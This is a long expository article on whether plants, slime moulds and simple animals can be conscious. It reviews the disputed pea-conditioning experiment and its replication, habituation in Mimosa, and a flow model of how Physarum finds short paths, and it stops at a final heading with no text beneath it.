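# Inferring consciousness from internal structure: plants, slime moulds and reflex-driven animals

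## What is being inferred, and why behaviour leaves it open

A creature is conscious, in the most basic sense, if it has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that creature. Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so biologists and philosophers infer it from what the creature does and how its body works. Few people find this inference difficult for a chimpanzee, whose behaviour and brain both resemble a human's. The inference is far less secure for plants, slime moulds and animals with small, simple nervous systems, all of which behave in ways that look like learning, planning or choice.

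Plants have no nerve cells and act mostly by growing, though a few can also move their leaves quickly. A slime mould such as *Physarum polycephalum* has no nerve cells either. In its feeding stage, the plasmodium, it is one giant cell with many nuclei and a network of tubes, and it can find a short path through a maze. Reflex-driven animals do have nerve cells, but most of their behaviour seems to follow fixed pathways from stimulus to action. A common example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that forages for bacteria in soil. "Reflex-driven" is a working description, not a zoological class, and it is doubtful whether it fits some of these animals.

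### Experience, cognition and intelligence

Philosophers call the basic kind of consciousness primary, or phenomenal, consciousness. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) argue at length against plant consciousness in *Debunking a myth*, and they begin by counting any experience, however faint or brief, as primary consciousness. A creature can have it without reflecting on its experiences, recognising itself in a mirror or remembering particular past events. So a plant would not need thoughts to qualify, and anyone who says that plants are not conscious is denying that they have any experience at all.

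Mallatt and colleagues divide primary consciousness into two aspects: experiencing a mental image of the world, and experiencing feelings, which at their simplest are just good or bad. In principle, a creature might see colours without anything feeling good or bad to it. Sentience here means the capacity to feel, above all to feel good or bad, but some authors, including Mallatt and colleagues, use the word for primary consciousness as a whole.

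Cognition means taking in, storing and using information to guide behaviour, with or without conscious experience. How much of this an organism must do to count as cognitive is a matter of choice. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, sets a fairly demanding threshold. The organism must combine several signals in a way that depends on context, select flexibly among responses, and use information that outlasts the immediate stimulus. It must also adjust as a whole, in a way that a simple stimulus-response description cannot capture. Rosciglione thinks these conditions can justify speaking of plant cognition, but only of a minimal, non-conscious kind.

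"Intelligence" is an even looser term. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Taiz, Alkon and colleagues noted that at least 70 definitions were in circulation, and were content to define it as the ability to receive and process information from the environment. By that definition every living cell is intelligent, and perhaps even chloroplasts are. The plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas, quoted in Pecere's *Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026), defines intelligence in terms of growth and development that vary adaptively during an individual's life. Plants plainly meet both definitions. Taiz and his co-authors are among the firmest opponents of plant consciousness, but they can grant plants this sort of intelligence without weakening their position, because it implies nothing about experience.

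The words "aware" and "purposeful" are ambiguous in the same way. Trewavas and his co-authors have described primary consciousness as the capacity to be aware of the environment and to integrate sensory information for purposeful behaviour. Mallatt and colleagues accept this description only if "aware" means that the organism feels something, not merely that it has receptors, and "purposeful" means willed, not merely adaptive. A root that bends away from a stone has detected it, but an observer does not know whether the root feels anything.

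A reflex is a response produced by a fixed pathway from stimulus to action. Learning may adjust its strength but doesn't change the pathway. An internal model is a state inside the organism that stands for features of the world or of its own body, and guides action when the organism cannot sense those features. In deliberation, the organism predicts the results of several possible actions and compares them before taking one. Taiz and colleagues describe how humans do this by holding elaborate hypothetical scenarios in working memory long enough to weigh their likely outcomes.

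### Two organisms and a barrier

Imagine two small organisms, A and B, in identical dishes, each with a wall between it and some food. Both move left along the wall, turn at its end and reach the food. A camera above the dishes records the same track at the same speed for both.

The food in A's dish gives off a chemical. The wall blocks it, so the chemical reaches A's side only by spreading round the open end, and its concentration rises steadily along the detour to the food. Receptors on A's surface detect slightly more of the chemical on one side of its body, and A moves in that direction. By repeating this step, A gets round the wall. A stores no record of the wall, the food's position or the route, which is determined by how the chemical is distributed in the dish.

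B's food gives off nothing, so B steers by memory. It explored the dish the day before, and some lasting change inside it now corresponds to where the wall ends and where the food lies.

The recorded tracks don't distinguish A from B, but an experimenter could do so by changing the dish. If the chemical were removed, A would stall or wander while B carried on. If the gap were moved to the other end of the wall overnight, A would take the new route at once, while B would probably head for the old one. That mistake would be better evidence that B had stored the layout than its earlier success.

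Mallatt and colleagues describe experiments by Tweedy and co-workers on how social amoebas and human cancer cells get round corners and through mazes. The cells break down the attractant molecules that reach them, which lowers the concentration nearby and creates a gradient that rises towards the source. They then follow this gradient. Advocates of conscious cells had taken such navigation as a sign of anticipation, but because this mechanism can explain it, navigation alone cannot support that claim.

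Even if all the tests show that B uses a stored layout, it does not follow that B experiences anything. Mallatt and colleagues treat planning from a mental map as a mark of consciousness, but the tests on B do not establish that further premise. The tests on A do not show that A feels nothing, either. A person can follow the smell of bread round a corner using a gradient and no map, and consciously smell the bread throughout. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in a passage that Pecere quotes, makes a related point about studies of what people can do unconsciously. The subjects were conscious people with a good deal going on in the background, so the results do not show that an animal with only the background abilities would have no experience.

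Inferring consciousness from behaviour therefore takes two inferences, one from the behaviour to the mechanism that produces it and another from the mechanism to experience. Experiments can often identify the mechanism, but inferring experience from it requires a theory of what experience depends on.

### Morgan's canon

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Under this rule, now called Morgan's canon, an observer credits both A and B with only gradient-following until someone has tested them without the gradient. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts an everyday example, in which Morgan's dog happened to lift a gate latch with its head, got out, and in time learned to open the gate. A visitor who saw only the learned behaviour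 might have supposed that the dog understood latches.

Morgan's canon is a sensible habit but works poorly as a general law. Morgan rejected the defence that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler origin for the canyon of the Colorado than long ages of erosion, yet geologists accept erosion. The explanation that credits an animal with more intelligence also often looks simpler, since "the dog worked it out" is shorter than any account of trial, error and habit. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher process where there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

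It is also unclear what makes one faculty lower than another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that two natural measures of simplicity can conflict. Counting mental processes may favour the view that chimpanzees learn only by association. Counting evolutionary changes may favour crediting both chimpanzees and humans with causal understanding, because the two species are closely related, even though this gives chimpanzees an extra process. For reasons like this, many philosophers think the canon impedes research. The encyclopedia makes a more modest suggestion that seems right, which is that where a species is already known to learn by association, researchers should rule out that explanation before proposing a more sophisticated one.

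In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) think that Morgan's reasoning was better than its reputation. They argue that it assumes that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions hold, behaviour that the lower faculty could already produce is no reason to think that the higher one evolved. However, Clatterbuck and Sober do not defend the canon itself, and the assumptions are substantial claims about evolution.

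More basically, the canon cannot determine whether plants and slime moulds have minds at all. Morgan was choosing between "reason or intellectual thought" and "practical sense experience", and both belong to a mind. The canon can therefore only lower an estimate of what a creature's mind does.

Morgan based his inferences about animal minds on internal structure. He imagined a chronometer with a mind that studies other timepieces by taking them apart. Where it finds works like its own, it infers a psychology like its own. When it opens a kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum instead of a spring and a balance-wheel, it declines to give an opinion. Morgan likewise suspended judgement on insects, crustaceans, molluscs, worms and amoebae, whose psychical states he thought might be like ours or markedly different, and he confined his book to the higher vertebrates. Much of the present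 argument about plants concerns whether biologists now know enough about internal structure to go further than he did.

### Kinds of learning

Reported learning is the behaviour that researchers cite most often in that argument, and the word covers several things.

Habituation is a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus. *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when its pot is dropped a short distance. If it folded them less with each drop, that would be habituation, provided that the decline wasn't caused by fatigue in the leaves or reduced sensitivity to the drop. Classical conditioning is learning that one stimulus predicts another. Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome before they were fed, and came to salivate at the sound alone. Operant learning is changing an action because of its results. A rat in a box pulls a lever by accident and gets food, and after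 a few trials it pulls the lever regularly.

The plant ecologist Monica Gagliano has argued that a plant which learns by association must also feel. In a passage that Taiz and colleagues quote, she holds that such learning depends on an internal system of values, which she takes to be a system of feelings. Mallatt and colleagues answer that scientists have always regarded classical conditioning as non-conscious, and that a rat's spinal cord can be conditioned after surgeons have cut it off from the brain. If they are right about the spinal cord, Gagliano's inference fails even if her plants did learn. Their reply assumes that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing, which they call the dominant view and adopt.

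### The dispute over plant neurobiology

The dispute goes back to 1880, when Charles and Francis Darwin compared the tip of a root to the brain of a lower animal, while noting that plants have no nerves. Its modern form dates from the mid-2000s. The Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior traces its origin to 2005, when its founders named it the Society for Plant Neurobiology. Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues (2006) presented the new field to other botanists in *Plant neurobiology*. Their stated aim was to learn how plants process information from their surroundings, not whether plants feel. They pointed to long-distance electrical signals, the transport of the growth hormone auxin, and chemicals in plants that also occur in animal nervous systems.

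Within a year, 36 plant scientists objected in a letter titled *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* (Alpi et al., 2007). They wrote that there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants, and that the field rested on "superficial analogies". They accepted most of the underlying facts, including that plant cells produce action potentials, the all-or-nothing electrical pulses seen in nerves, and contain substances resembling neurotransmitters. But they denied that shared molecules imply comparable organs. The society changed its name in 2009, by its own account to broaden its outlook, though Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019) attributes the change to criticism.

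By 2019 the debate was about consciousness itself. Taiz and colleagues compared plants with the brain structures that Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt had proposed as the minimum for consciousness in animals, and judged the likelihood of plant consciousness to be "effectively nil". Gagliano told Mongabay that scientists who accept without question that consciousness arises only from brains risk building on a mistaken assumption. Trewavas and the philosopher Paco Calvo replied to the charge of anthropomorphism by calling their critics' reasoning circular. Their objection has some force, since nothing without a brain can pass a test based entirely on animals that have one, but it is not evidence that plants feel.

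Another exchange over plant sentience followed in 2023, and the question was still open in 2026. In January, Lawrence (2026) presented research on organisms without neurons as a way to learn to recognise unfamiliar kinds of consciousness, in *What Counts As A Mind?* In June, Pecere found the balance between the two sides much the same as in Darwin's day, and doubted that a new label would help, since speaking of "P-intelligence" in plants leaves open what they have in common with us. In September, Rosciglione rejected conscious or deliberative intelligence in plants but left room for minimal cognition.

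### The order of questions

Rosciglione's method is to describe the phenomenon, then identify its mechanism, and only then ask whether cognitive terms fit. This order helps avoid a common mistake in this literature, arguing over what a behaviour means before anyone has established that it happens. Inferring consciousness requires more steps than these three.

1. Did the behaviour occur? The best-known report of conditioning in plants, from pea seedlings, ran into trouble here when another researcher could not reproduce it.
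2. What produces it? A chemical gradient and a memory can yield the same path.
3. Does the organism use an internal model? To find out, an experimenter has to remove the cues that it could otherwise follow.
4. Which structures are present? This is a matter of anatomy and physiology, and the answer can be the same for people who disagree about everything else.
5. Which theory of consciousness makes those structures matter? Without one, a list of parts has no bearing on experience.
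6. What does their absence show? If consciousness cannot occur without a structure, an organism that lacks it is not conscious. If the structure is merely one way of producing consciousness, its absence leaves the question where it was.

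## Checking that the behaviour occurred: learning experiments on plants

The best-known claim that a plant can learn by association comes from *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016). The researchers tried to train garden pea seedlings as Pavlov had trained dogs, with blue light in place of food and a breeze in place of the metronome, and concluded that the seedlings had learned. The result would be remarkable if correct, and the dispute over it covers most of the ways a study of plant learning can go wrong.

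### The pea experiment

An unconditioned stimulus, like Pavlov's food, produces the response without training, while a conditioned stimulus is a signal that is neutral at first. Pea shoots bend towards blue light, so Gagliano and colleagues used a blue LED as the unconditioned stimulus and the airflow from a small fan as the conditioned one. In a pilot test with a light on both sides and a fan on one, 30 seedlings showed no significant tendency to grow towards the fan or away from it.

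Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped plastic pipe fitted over its pot. Training took three days, with three two-hour sessions a day. In every session the fan blew for 90 minutes. The light came on an hour after the fan and stayed on for an hour, so the two overlapped for 30 minutes. The fan and the light were always on the same arm of the Y for about half the seedlings, and always on opposite arms for the rest. The experimenters switched both between the left and right arms on a fixed schedule, so that only the fan's position indicated where the light would appear.

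By the end of the third day the shoots were about a centimetre below the fork. On the fourth day, 26 seedlings had the fan but no light, and 19 controls had neither fan nor light. The experimenters placed the fan so that, if the seedlings had learned what it signalled, they would grow into the arm opposite the last light. Seedlings that were still following the last light would grow into the other arm.

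The next morning, all 19 controls were in the arm where the light had last shone. Among the seedlings tested with the fan, eight of 13 in the same-arm group (62%) had grown towards the fan, and nine of 13 in the opposite-arm group (69%) had grown away from it. Gagliano and colleagues compared each group with its own controls using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect. The p-values were 0.0027 for the same-arm group and 0.0017 for the opposite-arm group.

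The two training groups were a strength of the experiment. If moving air simply attracted or repelled pea shoots, one group would have grown the opposite way from what learning predicts.

### Markel's replication

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the training with 121 seedlings in the same-arm comparison, against 23 in the original study, and 82 in the opposite-arm comparison, against 22. Markel also made the scoring stricter. In the original study, one observer called out each seedling's direction to a colleague who had set up the test and knew the treatments. Markel removed the fans and lights, put the plants in random order and left the room while someone otherwise uninvolved in the experiment scored them.

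Trained plants and controls did not differ significantly in either comparison (p = 0.335 and p = 0.387). But the controls' behaviour had changed too. They grew into either arm almost at random instead of all following the last light. Their slight tendency to grow towards the last light was statistically significant in only one control group (p = 0.0243).

Markel tested 480 plants but could count only 283, a loss of about 40%. Most of the others grew too fast and entered an arm before the test day, or grew too slowly and still had not entered one after it. In the main comparisons, the losses were nearly equal between trained plants and controls, which matters because uneven losses on this scale can distort a result. Markel counted 61 of 95 trained plants and 60 of 95 controls in the same-arm condition, and 42 of 65 and 40 of 65 in the opposite-arm condition. The exclusions reduced statistical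 power but probably did not hide an effect. Markel points out that the 2016 paper mentions neither attrition nor rules for excluding plants, so readers cannot tell what happened to any seedlings that grew at the wrong speed.

### Why the controls decide the result

In the original experiment, 17 of the 26 seedlings tested with the fan grew as learning predicts. If each seedling had an even chance of growing either way, a result at least that strong would occur about 8% of the time. In a second experiment, Gagliano and colleagues trained and tested 18 seedlings during the plants' daytime, and 11 grew as predicted. The combined total is 28 of 44, and the probability of a result at least that strong is about 5%. This is weak evidence. The very small p-values came from comparing these seedlings with controls that all grew the other way. Learning could explain the 17 exceptions if undisturbed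 seedlings always follow the last light, but there is little to explain if they grow at random.

Taiz and colleagues found the controls' perfect score very surprising in itself. The last light went off at 17:00 on the third day, so the controls had to hold a direction overnight and enter the correct arm in darkness the next day. Gagliano and colleagues called this expected, but Taiz and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it in the long literature on phototropism, the growth of plants towards light. In darkness, a shoot tip normally moves in slow circles (circumnutation) and gradually returns to the vertical.

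They suggested that the maze itself could have preserved the direction. If a shoot tip happened to enter the lit arm during the last training session, the wall would stop it from straightening. The shoot would then continue up the same arm the next day because of the wall, but the plant would seem to have remembered the light.

To guard against this, Gagliano and colleagues checked after training that no seedling had entered an arm, but they did not record how far each tip was from the fork, because measuring would have disturbed the plants. The controls' preference almost disappeared in Markel's experiment, which excluded every plant that had entered an arm early. This would be expected if trapping had produced the original score, but other differences between the experiments could also explain it.

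Markel also suggested that a fan might interfere with growth towards light. The controls, without a fan, would then follow the last light, while the seedlings with a fan would scatter, whatever the fan had signalled in training. The 2016 figures fit this explanation nearly as well as they fit learning. To separate the two, an experimenter has to train seedlings with the moving light alone and switch on a fan only on the test day. The original study had no such group. Markel had two, with the fan on different sides, and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.17), but these plants barely followed the light, so there was little for a fan to disrupt. In the original study, 12 of 15 seedlings trained and tested during their night-time grew towards the last light even though the fan was blowing on the other side, which counts against disruption.

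### The exchange over the failed replication

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel's protocol could not have detected learning, because an unconditioned stimulus must reliably produce its response and the light in Markel's experiment did not. They had met the same problem in their own second experiment, which shifted the seedlings' day and night relative to the training hours. When training fell within the plants' day, all ten controls followed the last light and 61% of the tested seedlings followed the fan. When it fell partly outside the day, only 46% of controls followed the light, and the tested seedlings showed no sign of learning.

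They suspected stray light was the cause. Their mazes had stood about 20 cm apart in a 5.3-square-metre dark room. Markel's stood close together in a 1.5-square-metre cabinet, where light could leak from one maze to another or reflect off the walls.

The objection about the unconditioned stimulus is sound, and Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, conceded that the weak response to light had made learning harder to detect. However, Markel argued that the 100% response was what needed explaining. Most phototropism experiments use light from one side for three hours or more, whereas these peas had one hour, after earlier sessions with light from the other side. Dark-grown seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after an hour. Light in a Y-maze also comes mostly from above, which bends a shoot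 less than light from the side.

Markel admitted that the crowded cabinet had more background light. But all the LEDs were on at the same times, so stray light reached a seedling only while its own, much brighter LED was on. After adjusting photographs of the two set-ups to a common brightness scale, Markel concluded that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference.

Neither side produced new experimental data for this exchange. Markel followed the published method closely, with a related variety of pea, and this was not enough to reproduce the behaviour of the controls. The claim of learning depends on that behaviour, but the failure to reproduce it does not show that peas cannot learn.

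### Attempts since 2020

Cvrčková and Konrádová (2021), in *Associative learning in plants*, noticed that before training, the original seedlings grew under white fluorescent light and Markel's under a mixture of red and blue LEDs. Neither side had discussed this difference. Light colour affects how seedlings develop and later respond, so it might explain part of the discrepancy. Cvrčková and Konrádová left the question of learning open, but added that if learning is so sensitive to growing conditions, its biological relevance is questionable.

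Even sympathetic researchers have found the experiment hard to repeat. Paco Calvo's group, the MINT Lab at the University of Murcia in Spain, and Charles Abramson, a psychologist who has worked on plant learning, tried to replicate the pea study. The MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* identifies 11 problems that anyone repeating it faces, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus.

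The University of Murcia's account of the wider project makes the more basic criticism that the existing set-up cannot show whether the plants learn, because the mazes are opaque and nobody can watch the shoots inside them. The group planned a preregistered replication, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, using seeds from the original paper's corresponding author and time-lapse photography to follow the shoots. The account dates the project to 2018–2022 but gives no results. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry on *Learning by Association in Plants* lists only Markel's attempt and records it as failed.

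Despite this, the original result is still repeated as fact. For example, the review *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* (2024) presents associative learning in peas as demonstrated.

Other researchers have looked for associations in gene activity. Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and simulated drought together. Five or ten days later, they applied one of these alone and measured the activity of four selected genes. They report that, for three of the four, the plants used one stimulus as a predictor of the other. The result is preliminary because each condition had only three biological replicates. The stimuli were also less clearly neutral than a fan, because ultrasound and drought each changed the activity of many genes when applied alone.

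### Habituation in *Mimosa*

The evidence for habituation, a simpler kind of learning, is better. In 1873 Wilhelm Pfeffer reported that the leaflets of *Mimosa pudica* became less sensitive to repeated mechanical stimulation. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, describe a later experiment in which leaflets that had stopped closing when a drop of water hit them still closed when a finger touched them.

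In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) raised potted *Mimosa* plants 15 cm up a rail and dropped them onto a foam base 60 times in a row, five or ten seconds apart. They repeated this seven times in one day. The 56 plants lived in either dim or bright light. At first the plants folded their leaves when dropped, but some began to reopen them after only four to six drops, and eventually the drops no longer made them close. The response declined faster in dim light. This would make adaptive sense, because *Mimosa* loses up to 40% of its photosynthesis while its leaves are folded, and plants in dim light have less energy to spare.

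After the last set of drops, Gagliano and colleagues shook the plants for five seconds to test for fatigue and for reduced sensitivity to the drop (sensory adaptation). The leaves folded again, which is good evidence against fatigue.

The shaking test is weaker evidence against sensory adaptation. R. Biegler argued in 2017 that the experiment had not established habituation. In *Plants learn and remember* (2017), Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski answered that the plants could not have responded to the shaking without detecting it, so they had not lost their sensitivity. But a plant could become less sensitive to short falls and still respond to vigorous shaking. In an animal that has habituated, a strong new stimulus typically restores the response to the old one (dishabituation). Ten minutes after the shaking, the *Mimosa* plants were dropped another 60 times, and by the end their leaves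 were as open as before. Gagliano and colleagues saw this as habituation that had survived an interruption, but sensory adaptation to falling could produce the same result.

A long rest is a better test, because sensory adaptation should wear off while learning may last. Six days after training, the plants in dim light kept their leaves as open as on the training day, and other plants still showed the change after 28 days. But the experimenters measured the leaves only at the end of each set of 60 drops, so, as they acknowledged, the plants might have quickly habituated again on day six. They thought the 28-day results excluded this, because the leaves then opened more fully and with less variation, but rapid habituation could also produce that pattern.

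Their most useful evidence is an unquantified observation. On day six, some plants did not fold fully when dropped, and the rest reopened after two or three drops instead of four to six. If that is right, the earlier training left some trace, since even unusually quick habituation would be a lasting effect of experience. Measuring the response to the first drop would make the case much stronger.

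Abramson and Chicas-Mosier called for an independent laboratory to repeat the 2014 study. A field study in Costa Rica, *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021), partly meets that request. Wild *Mimosa* plants habituated to very light touches but not to simulated leaf damage, and they habituated faster if they had experienced the touches 15 days earlier. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the damaged plants kept responding, but a light touch may be more prone to sensory adaptation than damage is.

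Rosciglione points out that a lasting physiological change is not enough to establish learning. Some plants, for example, flower only after a period of cold, so they must retain some effect of it, but she does not count this as cognitive memory.

According to William & Mary, a university in Virginia, the psychologist Peter Vishton and his former student Paige Bartosh have reported that *Mimosa* can keep track of the number of events in its surroundings. This new claim goes further than habituation and will need the same scrutiny.

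### Other claims of conditioning

Attempts to show conditioning in *Mimosa* have gone much like those in peas. In an early experiment, researchers paired a gentle touch with an electric shock for four days and found no conditioning. Haney then reported conditioning with a change in illumination as the signal and touch as the unconditioned stimulus, but used no control groups. A later version with a better control also gave a positive result, but another team could not reproduce Haney's findings. Mallatt and colleagues cite a review by Adelman, who found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

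Latzel and Münzbergová made a similar claim about the wild strawberry, *Fragaria vesca*, which spreads by sending out offshoots that take root. They trained some plants with nutrient-rich soil in lit patches and others with it in shaded patches. They then made nutrient levels equal across the patches and recorded where the plants sent their offshoots. If the plants had learned, they should have favoured the light conditions in which they had previously found more nutrients.

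Mallatt and colleagues found Latzel and Münzbergová's results inconsistent. Plants trained in the light put significantly more offshoot biomass into lit patches (p < 0.05), but not more offshoots. Among plants trained in the shade, the relationship between number and biomass was reversed, and the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.1. Latzel and Münzbergová also sprayed some plants with a chemical that removes methyl groups from DNA, expecting it to erase what the plants had learned. The only significant effect was the opposite of what they predicted. According to Mallatt and colleagues, Latzel and Münzbergová never addressed these results and treated the study as positive.

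The strawberry study used two kinds of training and two measures of growth, so it had at least four chances to find an effect. If the four tests were independent, at least one would pass p < 0.05 by luck almost one time in five. The study is not good evidence of learning, but it is a reason to run a better experiment with one main measure chosen in advance.

### A checklist for claims of learning

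None of these studies meets all of the following conditions, although the work on habituation comes closest.

1. The unconditioned stimulus is effective. Before training, researchers should show that it reliably produces the response in the same variety of plant and the same apparatus.
2. The cue is neutral. It should have no effect on untrained plants, nor should it disrupt the response to the unconditioned stimulus. One group should also receive both stimuli equally often but unpaired. This guards against pseudoconditioning, in which repeated exposure to the unconditioned stimulus makes a plant respond to almost anything.
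3. The scorer is blind. Someone who does not know the treatments should score the plants by a rule fixed beforehand, such as Markel's requirement of more than 5 mm of growth into one arm.
4. The report accounts for every plant. It should say how many dropped out of each group, when and why.
5. In a habituation study, the controls separate learning from fatigue and sensory adaptation. A different stimulus can test for fatigue. To test for adaptation, researchers need a long rest and a measurement of the first response after it.
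6. Researchers name the main outcome before they see the data.
7. An independent laboratory obtains the same result, including the same behaviour in the controls.

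## Finding the mechanism: how a slime mould solves mazes and stores memories

Nobody seriously doubts that *Physarum polycephalum* finds short paths through mazes. How to interpret this ability depends on how the cell does it, and biologists understand the mechanisms behind the slime mould's behaviour better than those behind the behaviour of peas or *Mimosa*. They have a working model of its path-finding and, for most of its reported memories, at least a candidate for the physical trace.

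### A cell made of tubes

A plasmodium has millions of nuclei and can spread over 900 square centimetres. It crawls at up to 5 cm an hour, with a dense fan of cytoplasm at its leading edge and a network of tubes behind. The tube walls contain actomyosin, the same pair of proteins that makes muscles contract. The walls squeeze and relax in cycles of one to five minutes, driving fluid back and forth through the network. Over many cycles, slightly more fluid flows forward than back, so the front advances. Cheng (2022), in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, traces the cell's problem-solving to changes in this rhythm.

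Local conditions alter the rhythm. Near food or moisture, the cell contracts more often and softens, so fluid flows towards them. Light and some salts stiffen the cell and hold the fluid back. Each stretch of tube also draws its neighbours towards its own rhythm, so a stimulus at one end can affect the flow at the other. There seems to be no control centre, since a piece cut from a plasmodium reorganises itself into a complete one within minutes.

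### Mazes and railways

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported that a plasmodium had found the shortest path through a maze. The plasmodium filled the whole maze rather than starting at the entrance, and food lay at two points with four possible routes between them. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube joined the two food sources along the shortest route. Nakagaki and colleagues concluded that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence". A follow-up study, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), described the same sequence and suggested that interacting rhythms within the cell might explain it.

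Because the cell already lies in every corridor, it only has to keep some parts of its body and withdraw others, and does not have to predict where any corridor leads.

In a larger version of the task, Tero and colleagues (2010) placed food on a plate at the positions of railway stations around Tokyo and let a plasmodium spread over it. In about 26 hours the plasmodium thinned into a network comparable to the real railway in total length, efficiency and tolerance of broken links. Engineers have to trade these qualities off, and so does a foraging cell, because long tubes waste material but a cell with only one tube may lose contact with its food. Natural selection could have tuned the thinning process to balance these qualities well without the cell having any plan for the network.

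Results are less consistent in harder mazes. Reid and Beekman (2013) used a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 possible paths. The plasmodia sometimes built a network of minimal length but often built a longer one. After the experimenters changed the maze, the plasmodia often withdrew from it completely and grew through it again, and their new networks always contained a shortest path. Slime left over from the first attempt may have guided the second.

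### How the shortest tube survives

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki published a model of the pruning in 2007. It treats the plasmodium as a set of pipes that carry fluid from one food source to the other. The flow through a tube is

Q = D(p₁ − p₂)/L

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the tube's two ends and L is its length. D is its conductivity, which is greater in a wider tube. This is the ordinary law for slow flow in a pipe, and *An Improved Physarum polycephalum Algorithm for the Shortest Path Problem* combines it with a feedback: persistent flow thickens a tube, and a thicker tube carries more flow. A second equation expresses the feedback:

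dD/dt = f(|Q|) − D

Here |Q| is the size of the flow regardless of direction, and f is a function that increases with |Q|. Flow widens a tube, but every tube also shrinks at a rate set by its conductivity.

Suppose two tubes join the same two points, one of length 1 and the other of length 2. Both start with conductivity D = 1, the total flow stays at 1, and f(Q) = Q. Because the tubes share both ends, the pressure difference across them is the same, so the short tube carries a flow of 0.67 and the long tube carries half as much, 0.33. The short tube's conductivity changes at a rate of 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, and the long tube's at 0.33 − 1 = −0.67. Both tubes shrink at first, but the long one shrinks twice as fast. This diverts flow to the short tube, which soon stops shrinking and begins to recover.

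| Time | D, short tube | D, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only one tube can last, because the two share the same ends and therefore the same pressure difference. A tube keeps its width when its flow equals its conductivity, and with this choice of f that happens only when the pressure difference equals the tube's length, which is 1 for the short tube and 2 for the long one. Once the pressure difference has settled at 1, the long tube shrinks to nothing.

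Each tube responds only to its own flow, but the tubes affect one another through the pressure they share. No part of the cell measures a route, compares two routes or holds a plan of the maze. The route is not present in the cell until a single tube is left, running along it.

The outcome depends on f, which stands for whatever process in the tube wall responds to flow. If widening increases less than proportionally with flow, as with f(Q) = √Q, both tubes survive and the long one ends up with a fifth of the flow. Such a network keeps spare links, as the one on the Tokyo plate did. If widening increases more than proportionally, as with f(Q) = Q², the starting widths matter, and a long tube that begins more than four times as conductive as the short one will survive in its place. The model therefore guarantees the shortest path only under some assumptions, and real plasmodia do not always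 find it either.

A small change to the model also accounts for a more surprising result. In 2007 Nakagaki and colleagues had plasmodia connect two food sources across a plate partly under bright light, which the cell avoids. The tube bent at the edge of the light so more of its length lay in the dark, much as a ray of light bends when passing from air into water. The paths did not differ between wholly dark and wholly lit plates.

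Suppose tubes in the light shrink r times as fast as tubes in the dark. A lit tube then keeps its width only if the pressure difference equals r × L, so it behaves as if it were r times as long. The path with the smallest total of these weighted lengths survives. Refracted light follows the same rule, with travel time in place of weighted length. Uniform lighting weights every path equally, which is why the two uniform plates gave the same result.

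The model also contains a simple form of memory. If a tube's conductivity falls to zero, no fluid can flow through it to widen it again, so the missing tubes record where flow was once weak. *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum* (2025) develops this idea with an electrical version of the plasmodium. It maps the maze onto a grid of memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them.

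Other choices are harder to trace to the tubes. In a study by Reid and colleagues (2016), plasmodia extended into two strips of agar with different amounts of food along them, and eventually stopped exploring one strip to exploit the other. The researchers compared ten possible decision rules with the results. The best fit was a rule of intermediate complexity, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of food sites already found on it. Local reinforcement could produce this pattern without any part of the cell storing a count.

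Latty and Beekman found in 2011 that plasmodia had no preference between two equally good options, but began to prefer one when a third, worse option was added. Researchers had usually attributed such irrationality to how brains work. In 2019 Ray and colleagues recorded contractions at 50 points along a single tube stretched between two pieces of food. When the foods differed in quality, information seemed to pass from the rejected end towards the chosen one, but their method could not establish that the contractions caused the decision.

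### Memory left outside the body

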